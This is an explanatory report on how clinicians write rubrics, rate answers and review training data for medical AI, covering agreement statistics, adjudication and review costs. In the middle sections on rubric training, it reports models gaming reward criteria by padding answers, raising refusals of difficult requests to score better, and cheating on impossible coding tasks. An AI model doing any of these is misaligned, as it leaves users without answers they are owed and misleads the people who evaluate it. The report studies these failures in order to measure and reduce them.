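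A rubric can look sensible and still rank answers in the wrong order. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*. They used rubrics to evaluate, not train, software that turns recorded consultations into clinical notes. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians, working separately, each compared three to five machine-written notes, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric.

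An LLM judge then scored both notes three times. The rubric passed only if

highest score of the worst note < lowest score of the best note

If the best note scored 78, 80 and 74 and the worst scored 60, 65 and 71, the rubric would pass, because the worst note's highest score (71) is below the best note's lowest (74). If the worst note scored 75 even once, the rubric would fail. The 20 clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, and 3,060 passed. The team selected 1,646 of these, two per case. With the selected rubrics, the median gap between the best and worst notes was about 83 points out of 100. The gap is large partly because the team selected only rubrics that passed.

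The test confirms that the judge can reproduce the clinician's choice, but not that the choice was right or that the rubric captures the reason for it. A rubric that rewarded only length would pass whenever the clinician preferred the longer note. Three scoring runs do little to prevent this, because the judge gave nearly the same score each time. With no ties, a rubric based on an irrelevant feature would pass about half the time. Requiring it to pass on all five of five unrelated pairs of notes would reduce that to about 3%.

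Two clinicians' rubrics for the same case could both pass the acceptance test and still rank the notes in between differently. Shah and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median tau between clinicians was 0.47 to 0.57 for the first four versions of the software. It fell to between 0.38 and 0.43 for the last three, partly because the notes had improved and were harder to rank. For those later versions, rubrics written entirely by a language model agreed with the clinicians' rubrics about as well as those agreed with each other, with a tau of 0.42 to 0.46, although the model's rubrics had not gone through the acceptance test.

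A developer could run the same test before training. For the gabapentin emergency, the "worst" answer should be the warm, fluent reply that advises waiting, because an obviously bad answer would be too easy to catch. If the rubric scored that reply above the curt one, a doctor could change the points.

### Clinicians at OpenAI and Google

Two recent projects from large developers used clinicians more for evaluation than for writing training criteria. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment on 15 traits, such as truthfulness and caution about irreversible harm. A language model generated conversations that tested these traits in 12 fields, including health, and each conversation came with criteria for a good response. The study used physicians' work in tests such as HealthBench, whose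 rubrics physicians had written.

These conversations made up only 5% of the training data, but the resulting model beat a comparison model on 44 of 53 separate tests. A version trained without any health or science conversations also improved on health tests. Physicians' criteria can therefore detect improvements that came from quite different training data. This weakens the case for having clinicians write every training rubric, but not for having them write the tests.

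In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) at Google trained a model to conduct whole consultations, using more than 57,000 simulated cases that one language model wrote and another checked. In one case, a woman with swollen lips says she takes "a blood pressure pill". She names it as lisinopril, the cause of the swelling, only if the model asks what it is called.

The reward drew heavily on published instruments for assessing doctors' diagnoses, communication and notes. Good performance earned up to 3 points, of which conversational style contributed at most 0.33. In cases designed to test safety, the model lost 3 points for missing a warning sign, enough to cancel a perfect score. These cases made up only 2% of the training mix.

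Clinicians designed 299 of the test cases, and cancer specialists and other experts prepared 300 more. Physicians also compared the trained model with the original in 97 consultations without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model overall in 87.6% of the consultations, and considered its management plan safer in 42.3%, equally safe in 54.6% and less safe in 3.1%. In the simulated safety cases, the share with a missed warning sign fell from 45.5% to 31.5%, according to the same automated grading that guided training. The share with underestimated urgency hardly changed, at 4.0% before training and 4.5% after.

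### Learning to satisfy the list

Training against a rubric improves whatever the rubric rewards, which may not be what the patient needs. A longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria and loses points only if it meets a negative one. The rubric for the gabapentin emergency does not penalise a 2,000-word reply, although the daughter would have to search it for the advice to call an ambulance.

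The trained models show signs of this. The final model in *CLR-voyance* wrote about 8,300 characters per answer, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5, and had its largest lead on completeness (80.9% against 59.6%). In *ClinAlign*, training on machine-drafted medical rubrics raised the small model's score on a creative writing test from 13.2% to 50.5%. The model is unlikely to have learned to write fiction from medical criteria, so it may have become better at following requests or learned a style that LLM judges like.

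Nagar and colleagues reply that the extra length consists of clinical steps, not padding. Clinicians differ on whether they want those steps. In blind comparisons, the orthopaedic surgeons preferred the model with longer answers to GPT-5 in 85.6% of cases, and one comment described missing something as "medical negligence". The family doctors preferred it in only 48.0% and objected to exhaustive tests when resources were limited. A single rubric cannot suit both groups, so developers need to decide who will read the answers before they set the points.

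Developers can also penalise length directly. Liévin and colleagues deducted points from consultations of more than 30 turns, because without the penalty the model went through every possible symptom. The median consultation still grew from about 18 turns to 23 during training. Some of that growth was useful, since the physicians preferred the trained model's information gathering in 90.7% of comparisons. But cancer specialists complained that it often asked several questions at once, which could overwhelm a frightened patient.

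A model can also score well by learning to refuse difficult requests. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on their alignment tests, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in ordinary conversations. When they counted only the questions that both models had answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. The gains disappeared when they kept the same conversations but replaced the criteria with a general reward for helpfulness. The model evidently learned something from the criteria beyond refusing requests or becoming more familiar with the topics.

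In another of their experiments, a model trained only on health conversations became less likely to cheat on impossible coding tasks, and its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Rewarding good behaviour in medicine therefore need not make a model better at exploiting tests elsewhere, although this result concerns a broad set of traits and not a checklist of clinical facts.

Errors by the judge are harder to rule out. Qwen3-32B, the judge in *ClinAlign*, agreed with GPT-4.1 on 87.6% of HealthBench verdicts. If its mistakes were random, they would mostly slow training. Suppose that 12% of the time, the judge wrongly credited the warm gabapentin reply with advising the user to call an ambulance. The reply's reward would rise from 0.10 to 0.60 in those cases, but its average would be only 0.16, far below the curt reply's 0.75.

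A consistent mistake is more dangerous. If the judge always accepted "seek urgent help if she gets worse" as an instruction to call an ambulance, the warm reply would score 0.60 every time, and training would spread the phrase to other emergencies. A rising score would not reveal the problem. Clinicians could find it by reading some high-scoring answers during training, especially for questions where the patient needs immediate help.

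## How far clinicians agree with one another

If two pharmacists separately review the same answer about gabapentin and one approves it while the other rejects it, what the model learns depends on which one the developer happened to ask. Review can make training data reliable only if different clinicians usually reach the same verdict.

Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, though. In 1975, most doctors believed that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers, so a panel reviewing training data would have approved that explanation almost unanimously. Researchers later showed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, causes many ulcers and that antibiotics can cure them. If four of five reviewers overlook a patient's creatinine clearance of 22 mL/min and approve the standard gabapentin schedule, the fifth, who would reduce the dose, is right. Agreement statistics measure only how consistent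 ratings are (reliability), not how accurate they are (validity).

### Measuring agreement when harm is rare

Suppose two doctors read the same 100 answers and mark each one safe or unsafe:

| | Doctor B: unsafe | Doctor B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: unsafe | 2 | 3 |
| Doctor A: safe | 3 | 92 |

They agree on 94 answers. But each doctor flags only 5, and two people who flagged 5% of answers at random would agree most of the time as well. Both would flag an answer 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05) and both would pass it 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), which makes 90.5% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

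kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each doctor had flagged half of the answers and they had still agreed on 94%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.88. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) describe the paradox that raters who almost always agree can have a low kappa because one verdict is rare.

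Some studies therefore add a second statistic, Gwet's AC1, which uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, chance agreement is 2q(1 − q), where *q* is the average share of answers flagged. For the two doctors this is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and AC1 is 0.93. Kappa and AC1 also differ in real ratings. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.600 and an AC1 of 0.840. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn against describing AC1 with the words used for kappa, such as "fair" or "substantial". They also advise against comparing kappas from different studies, except in broad terms.

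A developer who reports only the AC1 of 0.93 would leave out the most important fact about these doctors, which is that they agreed on just 2 of the 8 answers that either of them considered unsafe. It is more informative to report agreement on each verdict separately:

agreement on unsafe = (2 × 2) / (2 × 2 + 3 + 3) = 40%

agreement on safe = (2 × 92) / (2 × 92 + 3 + 3) ≈ 97%

In *Clinicians' Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays* (Pehrson, Li and colleagues, 2025), six clinicians in Copenhagen labelled findings outside the lungs, such as fractures and medical devices, on 100 X-rays. They scored 0.87 on a version of kappa that does not adjust for how rare a finding is, a level conventionally called "almost perfect". Their agreement was 97% on absent findings but only 25% on present ones. The figure for present findings matters most to a developer who wants to train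 a model to detect fractures.

### Evidence from intensive care, psychiatry and radiology

Klug, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical Large Language Models in Intensive Care Medicine*, tested agreement on the kind of choice that preference training uses. Specialists at a Swiss university hospital wrote 200 questions, and Meditron-3, a 70-billion-parameter model, answered each one twice. Eight experts chose the answers they preferred and rated them on ten qualities. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.301, and their AC1 was 0.356. The two statistics are close because neither choice was rare. If the experts had only two options and picked each about equally often, a kappa of 0.301 means that any two of them agreed about 65% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance.

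The experts may have disagreed partly because both answers came from the same model, so many pairs were probably about equally good. But they also disagreed more about questions whose answers scored poorly, particularly on following guidelines, and those are the answers a developer most needs clear judgments on. Low agreement is not limited to one Swiss hospital, since clinicians rating safety on the MOOVE platform had a kappa of 0.306.

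Psychiatrists agreed no better after training together. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot answers on eight factors. They used detailed five-point scales that they had practised with for 90 minutes. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 depending on the factor. This measure is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters or chance. The psychiatrists' scores differed most for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least for answers about attention-deficit disorder.

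*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) examines how disagreement between doctors affects models trained on their judgments. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital each graded the same 60 cases from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable), based on six measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. The researchers trained one model on each consultant's grades, then ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a separate database. Agreement between pairs of models averaged a kappa of 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48.

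Each model had learned its consultant's grading habits. One consultant gave the middle grade, C, to 3.3% of cases and E to 10.0%, while another gave C to 36.7% and E to 1.7%. On the new patients, the first consultant's model assigned E to 11.2% of records and the second's to 1.5%. Both models had reproduced their own consultant's grades well, so neither consultant was grading carelessly. These were small classifiers trained on very few cases. A language model trained on thousands of items from many clinicians would blend their habits, but it could still copy one person's habits on a topic that only one clinician had reviewed.

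Hiring more experienced annotators helps mainly with difficult tasks. In *Impact of Radiologist Experience on AI Annotation Quality in Chest Radiographs*, Multusch, Hansen and colleagues (2025) asked five medical students, five junior radiologists and five senior radiologists to outline structures on 53 X-rays. They scored each outline from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (perfect overlap) against a reference outline agreed by three senior radiologists. For patches of pneumonia, which have blurred edges, students averaged 0.516 and seniors 0.631. The differences were much smaller for the heart and lungs, and the most experienced reader was only average on most structures. The comparison may slightly favour the seniors, because people with similar training drew the reference outlines.

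### Which disagreements more raters can cure

Clinicians disagree for several reasons, and adding raters solves only one of them:

| Cause | Example | Do more raters help? | Better remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A doctor misreads a clearance of 22 as 72 | Yes, if the others don't make the same slip | A second reading |
| Vague instructions | One rater marks a missing drowsiness warning as unsafe, another marks only wrong doses | No | A clearer criterion |
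| Missing patient details | The question doesn't give the creatinine clearance | No | Adding the detail, or rewarding answers that ask for it |
| Regional practice | One doctor would order a blood test first, another works where there is no laboratory | No | Stating the setting |
| Clinical uncertainty | Doctors weigh pain relief against the risk of a fall differently | They measure the split but don't remove it | An answer that explains the choice |

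A majority vote corrects most slips. If three reviewers each give the wrong verdict on 10% of items by accident, independently of one another, the majority will be wrong on only 2.8%. A developer can estimate how common slips are by showing reviewers the same items twice. When Pehrson and colleagues did this after at least three weeks, the clinicians' agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.94 on the adjusted kappa. That corresponds to a different label about 3% of the time, nearly half the rate of about 6.5% between two clinicians.

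The psychiatrists disagreed for a different reason. One factor was whether an answer made the limits of an AI system clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5 and explained in interviews that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that neither averaging nor a larger panel can resolve such differences, because the psychiatrists hold different but defensible views.

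By the standard formula, averaging the scores of about 32 psychiatrists could raise the reliability of this factor from 0.087 to 0.75, which is conventionally considered excellent. But the average might be a compromise that none of the 32 would defend. It would be cheaper to decide whether answers must include the reminder and write the decision into the criterion. The psychiatrists could then apply the policy consistently, even if they still disagreed about it.

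There is some evidence that precise criteria improve agreement. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) sets out criteria, developed with psychologists and psychiatrists, for what a safe reply to someone with symptoms of psychosis should contain. Non-specialist raters using these criteria reached substantial agreement on a subject where Jafari's psychiatrists had differed most. The studies used different answers and scales, so the comparison is loose. Raters can also apply a criterion consistently without being able to tell whether it is a good one.

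Physicians seem to disagree more when a question is unclear or lacks context than when the medicine is uncertain. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion. Other physicians had tagged some of the questions by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguous, 13.4% where the only uncertainty was medical, and 13.2% where there was none. Medical uncertainty may add little disagreement because the criteria for such questions are often about whether the answer admits the uncertainty, and doctors can agree on that while disagreeing about treatment.

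The tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so rewriting questions would leave most of it in place. Differences in strictness between physicians account for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute most of the remainder to inconsistency specific to each case. But their statistical model has no separate term for how good each answer was, so some of this apparent inconsistency must be real differences between answers.

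### Turning several verdicts into one label

Most developers who collect several verdicts combine them by majority vote. This usually corrects individual slips, but the label is wrong when most reviewers are wrong. It also detects rare harms poorly, because the vote discards a danger that only one of three reviewers notices.

In the Glasgow study, a model trained on the majority grades of all 11 consultants scored 0.254 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.438 when the researchers included only the consultants whose own models had reproduced their grades well. Sylolypavan and colleagues recommend this kind of selection, but their test exaggerates its value. It counted a prediction as correct only if patients about to leave intensive care alive got an A and patients about to die got an E, so any panel that preferred the middle grades was bound to do badly. The advantage was slight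 under a more lenient conversion of grades applied to several hours of readings. Selecting consultants this way also rewards consistency, so a doctor who graded every patient C would pass easily.

A more refined approach weights raters by their estimated accuracy. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. In outline, the procedure is:

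1. Take the majority verdict as a provisional truth for each item.
2. Estimate how often each rater is wrong in each direction, compared with that provisional truth.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible truth, giving more weight to raters with low error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Suppose the procedure has estimated that 5% of answers are unsafe, that a pharmacist flags 90% of unsafe answers and 1% of safe ones, and that two doctors each flag 30% of unsafe answers and 5% of safe ones. If only the pharmacist flags an answer, then

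unsafe: 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.0221

safe: 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0086

P(unsafe) = 0.0221 / (0.0221 + 0.0086) ≈ 72%

A majority vote would have labelled the answer safe. According to the manual for Stan, a statistical modelling program, the method extends easily to data in which each rater has seen only some of the items, as in most large review projects.

The procedure can misjudge which raters are accurate. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls it a "popularity contest for labels" because it estimates raters' accuracy from their agreement with their peers. If both doctors always overlook kidney function, the procedure may treat the pharmacist's warnings about it as false alarms and give her less weight. Developers can guard against this by including items with known answers, such as planted errors, and estimating each rater's accuracy from those.

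Adjudication lets the person in the minority explain what she saw. The best-known case for it is *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), a Google study of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 usable photographs on a five-step scale, then discussed every image on which they differed until all three agreed. Each specialist alone had found between 74.4% and 82.1% of the images that the final consensus graded as moderate or worse disease. Their majority vote had found 88.1%, and they identified the remaining 25 of 210 images only through discussion.

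The specialists discussed only images they had graded differently, so at least one of them must have disagreed with the others about each of those 25. A vote would have discarded that person's observation. Only 10 images moved in the other direction, from moderate disease to mild or none. However, discussion could not reveal disease that all three had missed, and no independent test confirmed the consensus. A confident specialist might also have talked a colleague out of a correct grade.

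Discussion also improved the grading rules. Krause and colleagues compared the retina specialists' consensus with the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists and found 193 differences. In 36% of them, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 20% involved marks that looked like disease, such as dust on the lens, and 16% were disagreements about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage. The retina specialists found that the official definitions were unclear in some cases, and many of their own disagreements ended once they agreed on more precise definitions.

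Adjudication takes a lot of time, so the team used it for only 3,737 of its development images, or 0.22%. It used these images to choose the model's settings and trained the model on more than 1.6 million others with unadjudicated grades. It didn't test adjudicated labels as training data. The finished model performed about as well as individual specialists, but the team had also enlarged the training set, raised the image resolution and changed the network, so the results don't establish how much adjudication contributed.

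For text, a developer could send an adjudicator only the items on which reviewers disagree about safety. In the example of 100 answers, that would be 6. The adjudicator should see the reasons for both verdicts, but preferably not the reviewers' names or seniority.

Training data should preserve some disagreements between clinicians. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) gives the example of a bone marrow cell on the border between two types. A majority vote gives the cell a definite label and removes any sign that experts were unsure. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, instead kept a range of possible diagnoses for each skin condition and gave each diagnosis a probability.

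Preference training can use a spread of opinion directly. If a share *s* of clinicians prefer answer A, the loss for one comparison becomes

loss = −s log σ(z) − (1 − s) log σ(−z)

where *z* is the model's margin in favour of A, the expression in brackets in the DPO formula. The loss is lowest when σ(z) equals *s*. If three of five clinicians prefer A, training pushes the model towards a 60% preference and no further. With a majority label, *s* is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, as if all five had agreed.

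Keeping reviewers' disagreement in the training data suits differences of judgment, such as how to weigh pain relief against the risk of a fall, but not errors. If one of five reviewers approves 1,800 mg of gabapentin a day because he misread the patient's clearance, the training data should not count that overdose as 20% acceptable. The developer therefore has to find out why people disagreed before deciding whether to keep the disagreement, and can do so only if reviewers record their reasons.

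### Who is on the panel

Every method of combining verdicts depends on which clinicians the developer asked. The experts in the study by Klug and colleagues all worked at one Swiss university hospital, and Sylolypavan's 11 consultants all worked at one hospital in Glasgow. Each group probably shared protocols, equipment and teachers, so a wider range of doctors might agree even less.

The name *MedPAIR* (Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) refers to a comparison of "Physicians and AI", but the study recruited 36 physician trainees, some of them medical students, with an average age of 26. They answered exam-style questions and marked which sentences in each case were relevant. Only 2,918 of their 6,224 responses were correct. The researchers sensibly discarded the incorrect ones before taking a majority vote on relevance, but this left 1,404 of the original 2,000 questions, and the missing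 ones were probably harder. The paper describes the trainees clearly, but a developer who reused the labels as "physician consensus" would be overstating them.

A panel from a single specialty tends to miss what other specialties look for. In *CLR-voyance*, for example, surgeons and family doctors disagreed about exhaustive answers. If a panel had eight surgeons and two family doctors, a majority vote would nearly always follow the surgeons, and the Dawid–Skene procedure might classify the family doctors as inaccurate. Similarly, if two doctors from rural clinics sat on a panel with eight from large hospitals in rich countries, their objections to an answer that assumes same-day blood tests are available would look like errors.

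High agreement can mean that a panel is too uniform. Adding a pharmacist, a nurse and a doctor from a poorer country would probably lower its kappa, even if they caught dangers the others had missed. To find out whether disagreements follow reviewers' backgrounds, a developer needs to store each reviewer's profession, specialty, country and experience with the verdict, and compare agreement within groups with agreement between them. If pharmacists agree with one another about gabapentin doses but not with surgeons, the developer should send questions about doses to pharmacists.

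## The cost of clinicians' time

Second readers, adjudicators and pharmacists for dosing questions can all make review more reliable, but they also make it more expensive. A developer can estimate the total as follows:

cost = items × reviewers per item × (minutes per item / 60) × hourly rate + training + adjudication + re-review

Suppose 20 clinicians, paid $150 an hour, review 10,000 items about medicines. If two of them read each item and each spends five minutes on it, the reading takes 1,667 hours and costs $250,000. Training all 20 for three hours adds $9,000. If the two readers disagree on 10% of the items and an adjudicator paid the same rate spends ten minutes on each of those, adjudication adds $25,000, for a total of $284,000.

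The developer also has to keep paying for review, because guidelines change. If 5% of the items go out of date each year, having two clinicians reread them costs another $12,500 a year, assuming the developer knows which items to reread. MeditronFO's final corpus has about nine questions per guideline. If a provenance record links those questions to the guideline, a clinician could recheck them all in about 45 minutes when it is revised. Exam questions about the same treatment have no such link, so someone would have to search for them.

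### How long a review takes

The time per item varies widely with the task. The eye surgeons in India took 28 seconds on average to approve or edit a short answer, and 52 seconds to write one. In the Chinese project, 160 physicians each approved about 90 explanations per working day, which would have left at most about five minutes for each in an eight-hour day. Geng and colleagues report that one preference item took about 30 minutes, because the physician had to read a question and two answers and check them against a detailed rubric.

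Answers to difficult questions take the longest to write. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that at least 300 people earned $100 an hour answering PhD-level science questions for OpenAI, and that each question took them about two hours.

| Task | Time per item | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Approving or editing a short answer | 28 seconds | $1.17 |
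| Writing a short answer | 52 seconds | $2.17 |
| Checking a question and its explanation | up to 5 minutes | up to $12.50 |
| Checking a preference item against a rubric | 30 minutes | $75 |
| Writing an expert answer to a hard question | 2 hours | $300 |

The cheapest reviews may not be good value, because they leave clinicians no time to look anything up. Five minutes is more realistic for an item with a patient history and an explained answer.

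### What developers pay

AI companies now pay for doctors' and lawyers' time through recruiting platforms such as Mercor (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026). Mercor's job listing *Medical Expert* advertised $130 to $180 an hour for US doctors with at least two years of clinical practice. The trade site Built In gives a similar range, $130 to $170, for primary care physicians. Mercor's average across all its experts is lower, at $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026).

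Doctors' own reports roughly match the listings. Mozibox's *AI Tutoring Compensation* reports a median of $170 an hour and a range of $100 to $420, though it had only 23 respondents, all self-selected. Other platforms advertise less. A listing on the job board of the radiology society RSNA offered up to $120 an hour, and medical rates at DataAnnotation start at $50. In early December 2026, median advertised rates for experts in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*.

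A reasonable estimate of an American doctor's pay for this work is $150 an hour. The developer will usually pay more than the doctor receives, because the platform has to cover its own costs.

Geng and colleagues paid far less. Their ten licensed physicians, each with at least five years of clinical practice, received $4 per item, or about $8 an hour at the reported pace. They describe this as significantly above market rates, but according to the appendix, they are comparing it with pay for ordinary text annotation. The developers work for a Chinese company, so the physicians were probably in China, where doctors earn less than in the United States. Paying per item also rewards haste, since a physician who finished each item in ten minutes would have earned $24 an hour.

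### The price of reading everything

One reader spending five minutes on each of MeditronFO's 533,888 items would need about 44,500 hours, or 25 years of full-time work.

| Work | Hours | Cost at $150 an hour | Cost at $8 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300-item sample, 5 minutes each | 25 | $3,750 | $200 |
| Whole corpus, 5 minutes each | 44,491 | $6.7 million | $356,000 |
| Whole corpus, 30 minutes each | 266,944 | $40.0 million | $2.1 million |

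By comparison, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used 804 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) for the main training runs of all six models, which would cost about $8,000 at an assumed $10 per GPU-hour. Having clinicians read the corpus once, at five minutes per item and American rates, would cost roughly 830 times as much. Reviewing the 300-item sample would cost less than half as much as the training. The 804 hours exclude the computing used to generate the corpus and run the other experiments, so the project's total computing cost was higher.

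A university laboratory could hardly pay $6.7 million for one reading, but a large company could. Mercor pays its experts about $2 million a day, according to Fortune, so the reading would cost less than it pays them in four days. The 260 physicians who work with OpenAI could finish it in about four months at ten hours a week each. The cost also seems more reasonable if the corpus is public and many developers train models on it.

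### Ways to spend a fixed budget

Suppose a team has $150,000, which buys 1,000 hours of clinicians' time, or 12,000 five-minute readings. Spread over the whole corpus, those hours would allow less than seven seconds per item. That is too short to read most patient histories, so the team has to choose which items clinicians will read.

The comparison of options assumes that 2% of all items, about 10,700, contain a dangerous error, and that the share is 10% among the 12,000 items on the riskiest topics, such as drug doses in kidney disease. It also assumes that each reader catches 70% of the errors, independently of the other readers.

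| How the team spends 12,000 readings | Dangerous errors caught |
|---|---|
| 12,000 random items, read once | 168 |
| 6,000 random items, read twice | 109 |
| 12,000 riskiest items, read once | 840 |
| 6,000 of the riskiest items, read twice | 546 |

Reading the riskiest items once catches the most. A second reading finds only what the first one missed, so it is usually better to read a new item. The exception is when the unread items are much safer. If an item's chance of error was *p* before the first reading, *q* is the chance for an unread item, and each reader catches a share *c* of errors, then a second reading catches more when

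q < p × (1 − c)

With *p* at 10% and *c* at 70%, the threshold is 3%. The rest of this corpus has an error rate of about 1.8%, so a team with more money should read the risky items a second time before starting on the others. The threshold is lower if the first and second readers tend to miss the same errors.

Second readers also protect against bad corrections, like those the dermatology physicians made to CORA's correct answers. Sending a second clinician only the items that the first wants to change takes less clinician time than having everything read twice. If the first wants to change 15% of 12,000 items, this adds 1,800 readings.

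Even the best option in the table leaves 92% of the dangerous errors in the corpus. Clinicians can affect many more items by working on prompts and rules. Suppose a prompt fails to ask for kidney function, and this spoils about 2,600 (2%) of the 129,767 guideline questions. A clinician who notices the pattern could rewrite the instruction in an afternoon, but the developer would then have to regenerate the questions and pay someone to read a new sample.

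Geng and colleagues saved time in a similar way by having clinicians correct batches of rubrics. If each rubric took 30 minutes to check, a batch of 500 would take 250 hours, compared with 25,000 hours for all 50,000 training examples.

Reviewing a random sample should usually come first, even though it corrects very few items. The comparison above depends on guesses about error rates, and 25 hours of reading would replace some of those guesses with estimates from the sample. The review could also show which prompts need rewriting.

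### Choosing what to read first

A simple rule for ranking items is

value per minute = (chance of an error × harm it would do × chance of catching it) / minutes needed

Consider two groups of items. In the first, 2.5% of the answers give a dangerous dose to patients with kidney disease, and a clinician catches 70% of them at five minutes per item. In the second, 17% of the questions are ambiguous, and a clinician catches 90% of those at three minutes per item. If a dangerous dose is 100 times as harmful as an ambiguous question, the values are

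dangerous doses: 0.025 × 100 × 0.7 / 5 = 0.35

ambiguous questions: 0.17 × 1 × 0.9 / 3 = 0.051

Doses rank first by a factor of about seven, even though errors are much rarer among them. Nobody can measure harm precisely enough to justify the figure of 100, but doses still rank first as long as a dangerous dose is at least 15 times as harmful as the other kind of error. The estimate of harm should also reflect how often people ask about the subject, since an error about a common drug will reach more patients.

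The chance of catching an error depends on the reviewer. If a pharmacist catches 90% of wrong doses and a surgeon reading at the same speed catches 30%, the pharmacist catches as many in one hour as the surgeon does in three. When reviewers' fees differ, the developer should compare errors caught per dollar instead of per minute.

Automated screening can roughly estimate where errors are. Two LLM judges, Gemini and Gemma, screened MeditronFO and marked the following shares of each dataset as containing an unsafe recommendation. The last column is based on ten minutes of review per vignette and five per other item, because most of the corpus's longest items are vignettes.

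| Dataset | Marked unsafe (Gemini / Gemma) | Unsafe items read per hour (Gemini / Gemma) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing public questions | 1.0% / 0.5% | 0.12 / 0.06 |
| Synthetic questions modelled on them | 1.5% / 4.5% | 0.18 / 0.54 |
| Guideline questions | 3.0% / 9.5% | 0.36 / 1.14 |
| Synthetic vignettes | 14.0% / 6.5% | 0.84 / 0.39 |

Clinicians should start with the vignettes if they go by Gemini's results, or with the guideline questions if they go by Gemma's. Either way, they should review the existing exam questions last. The judges missed too much in the clinician's audit for these percentages to be reliable as error rates, but using them is still better than having clinicians divide their time equally among the datasets.

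### Costs outside the budget

Doctors who review data during working hours are not seeing patients. The 44,500 hours needed to read MeditronFO once would be enough for about 133,000 appointments of 20 minutes each. Reviewing the 300-item sample would take the time of only 75 appointments.

Many doctors do this work in their spare time instead. Mozibox's *What Doctors Are Earning to Train Medical AI* reports that several spend 10 to 20 hours a week on it alongside full-time clinical jobs, sometimes late at night. This doesn't take appointments away from patients, but a tired reviewer is more likely to miss a detail such as a creatinine clearance of 22. A developer could check for this by comparing how many planted errors reviewers catch at different times of day.

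Some projects don't pay clinicians. The clinicians who wrote MeditronFO's prompts and audited its items took part "voluntarily without remuneration", as did those who supplied vignettes and preferences through the MOOVE platform. Volunteers make possible research that a university could not otherwise afford. If each of the 26,804 comparisons analysed from MOOVE took five minutes, they would have cost about $335,000 at $150 an hour. But unpaid work favours clinicians with spare time and secure salaries, and a doctor running a rural clinic alone may have neither. At the same rates, the 60-item audit would have cost about $750, so there is little financial reason to rely on volunteers for small audits.

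Paid reviewers often have little security. Fortune describes contractors with no set hours and projects that last weeks or months. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature, follows a writer whose first Mercor project stopped two days after she started and was then cancelled. She had to install monitoring software, and managers referred to the company buying the data only as "the client". She is not a clinician, but Mercor also warns international physicians in its *Healthcare Expert* listing that projects may end early "depending on needs and performance".

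This insecurity can affect the data. A reviewer who needs the next contract has a reason to work quickly and avoid complaints, particularly if the developer judges reviewers by speed or by agreement with colleagues. The pharmacist who is alone in objecting to a gabapentin dose could score poorly on both measures. Developers can reduce the pressure by guaranteeing a fixed number of hours, paying for time spent looking things up, and judging reviewers by the planted errors they catch.

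Mercor's listing offers doctors 20% of the earnings of anyone they refer, up to a limit. Doctors will probably refer colleagues or people they trained with, who are more likely to share their blind spots.

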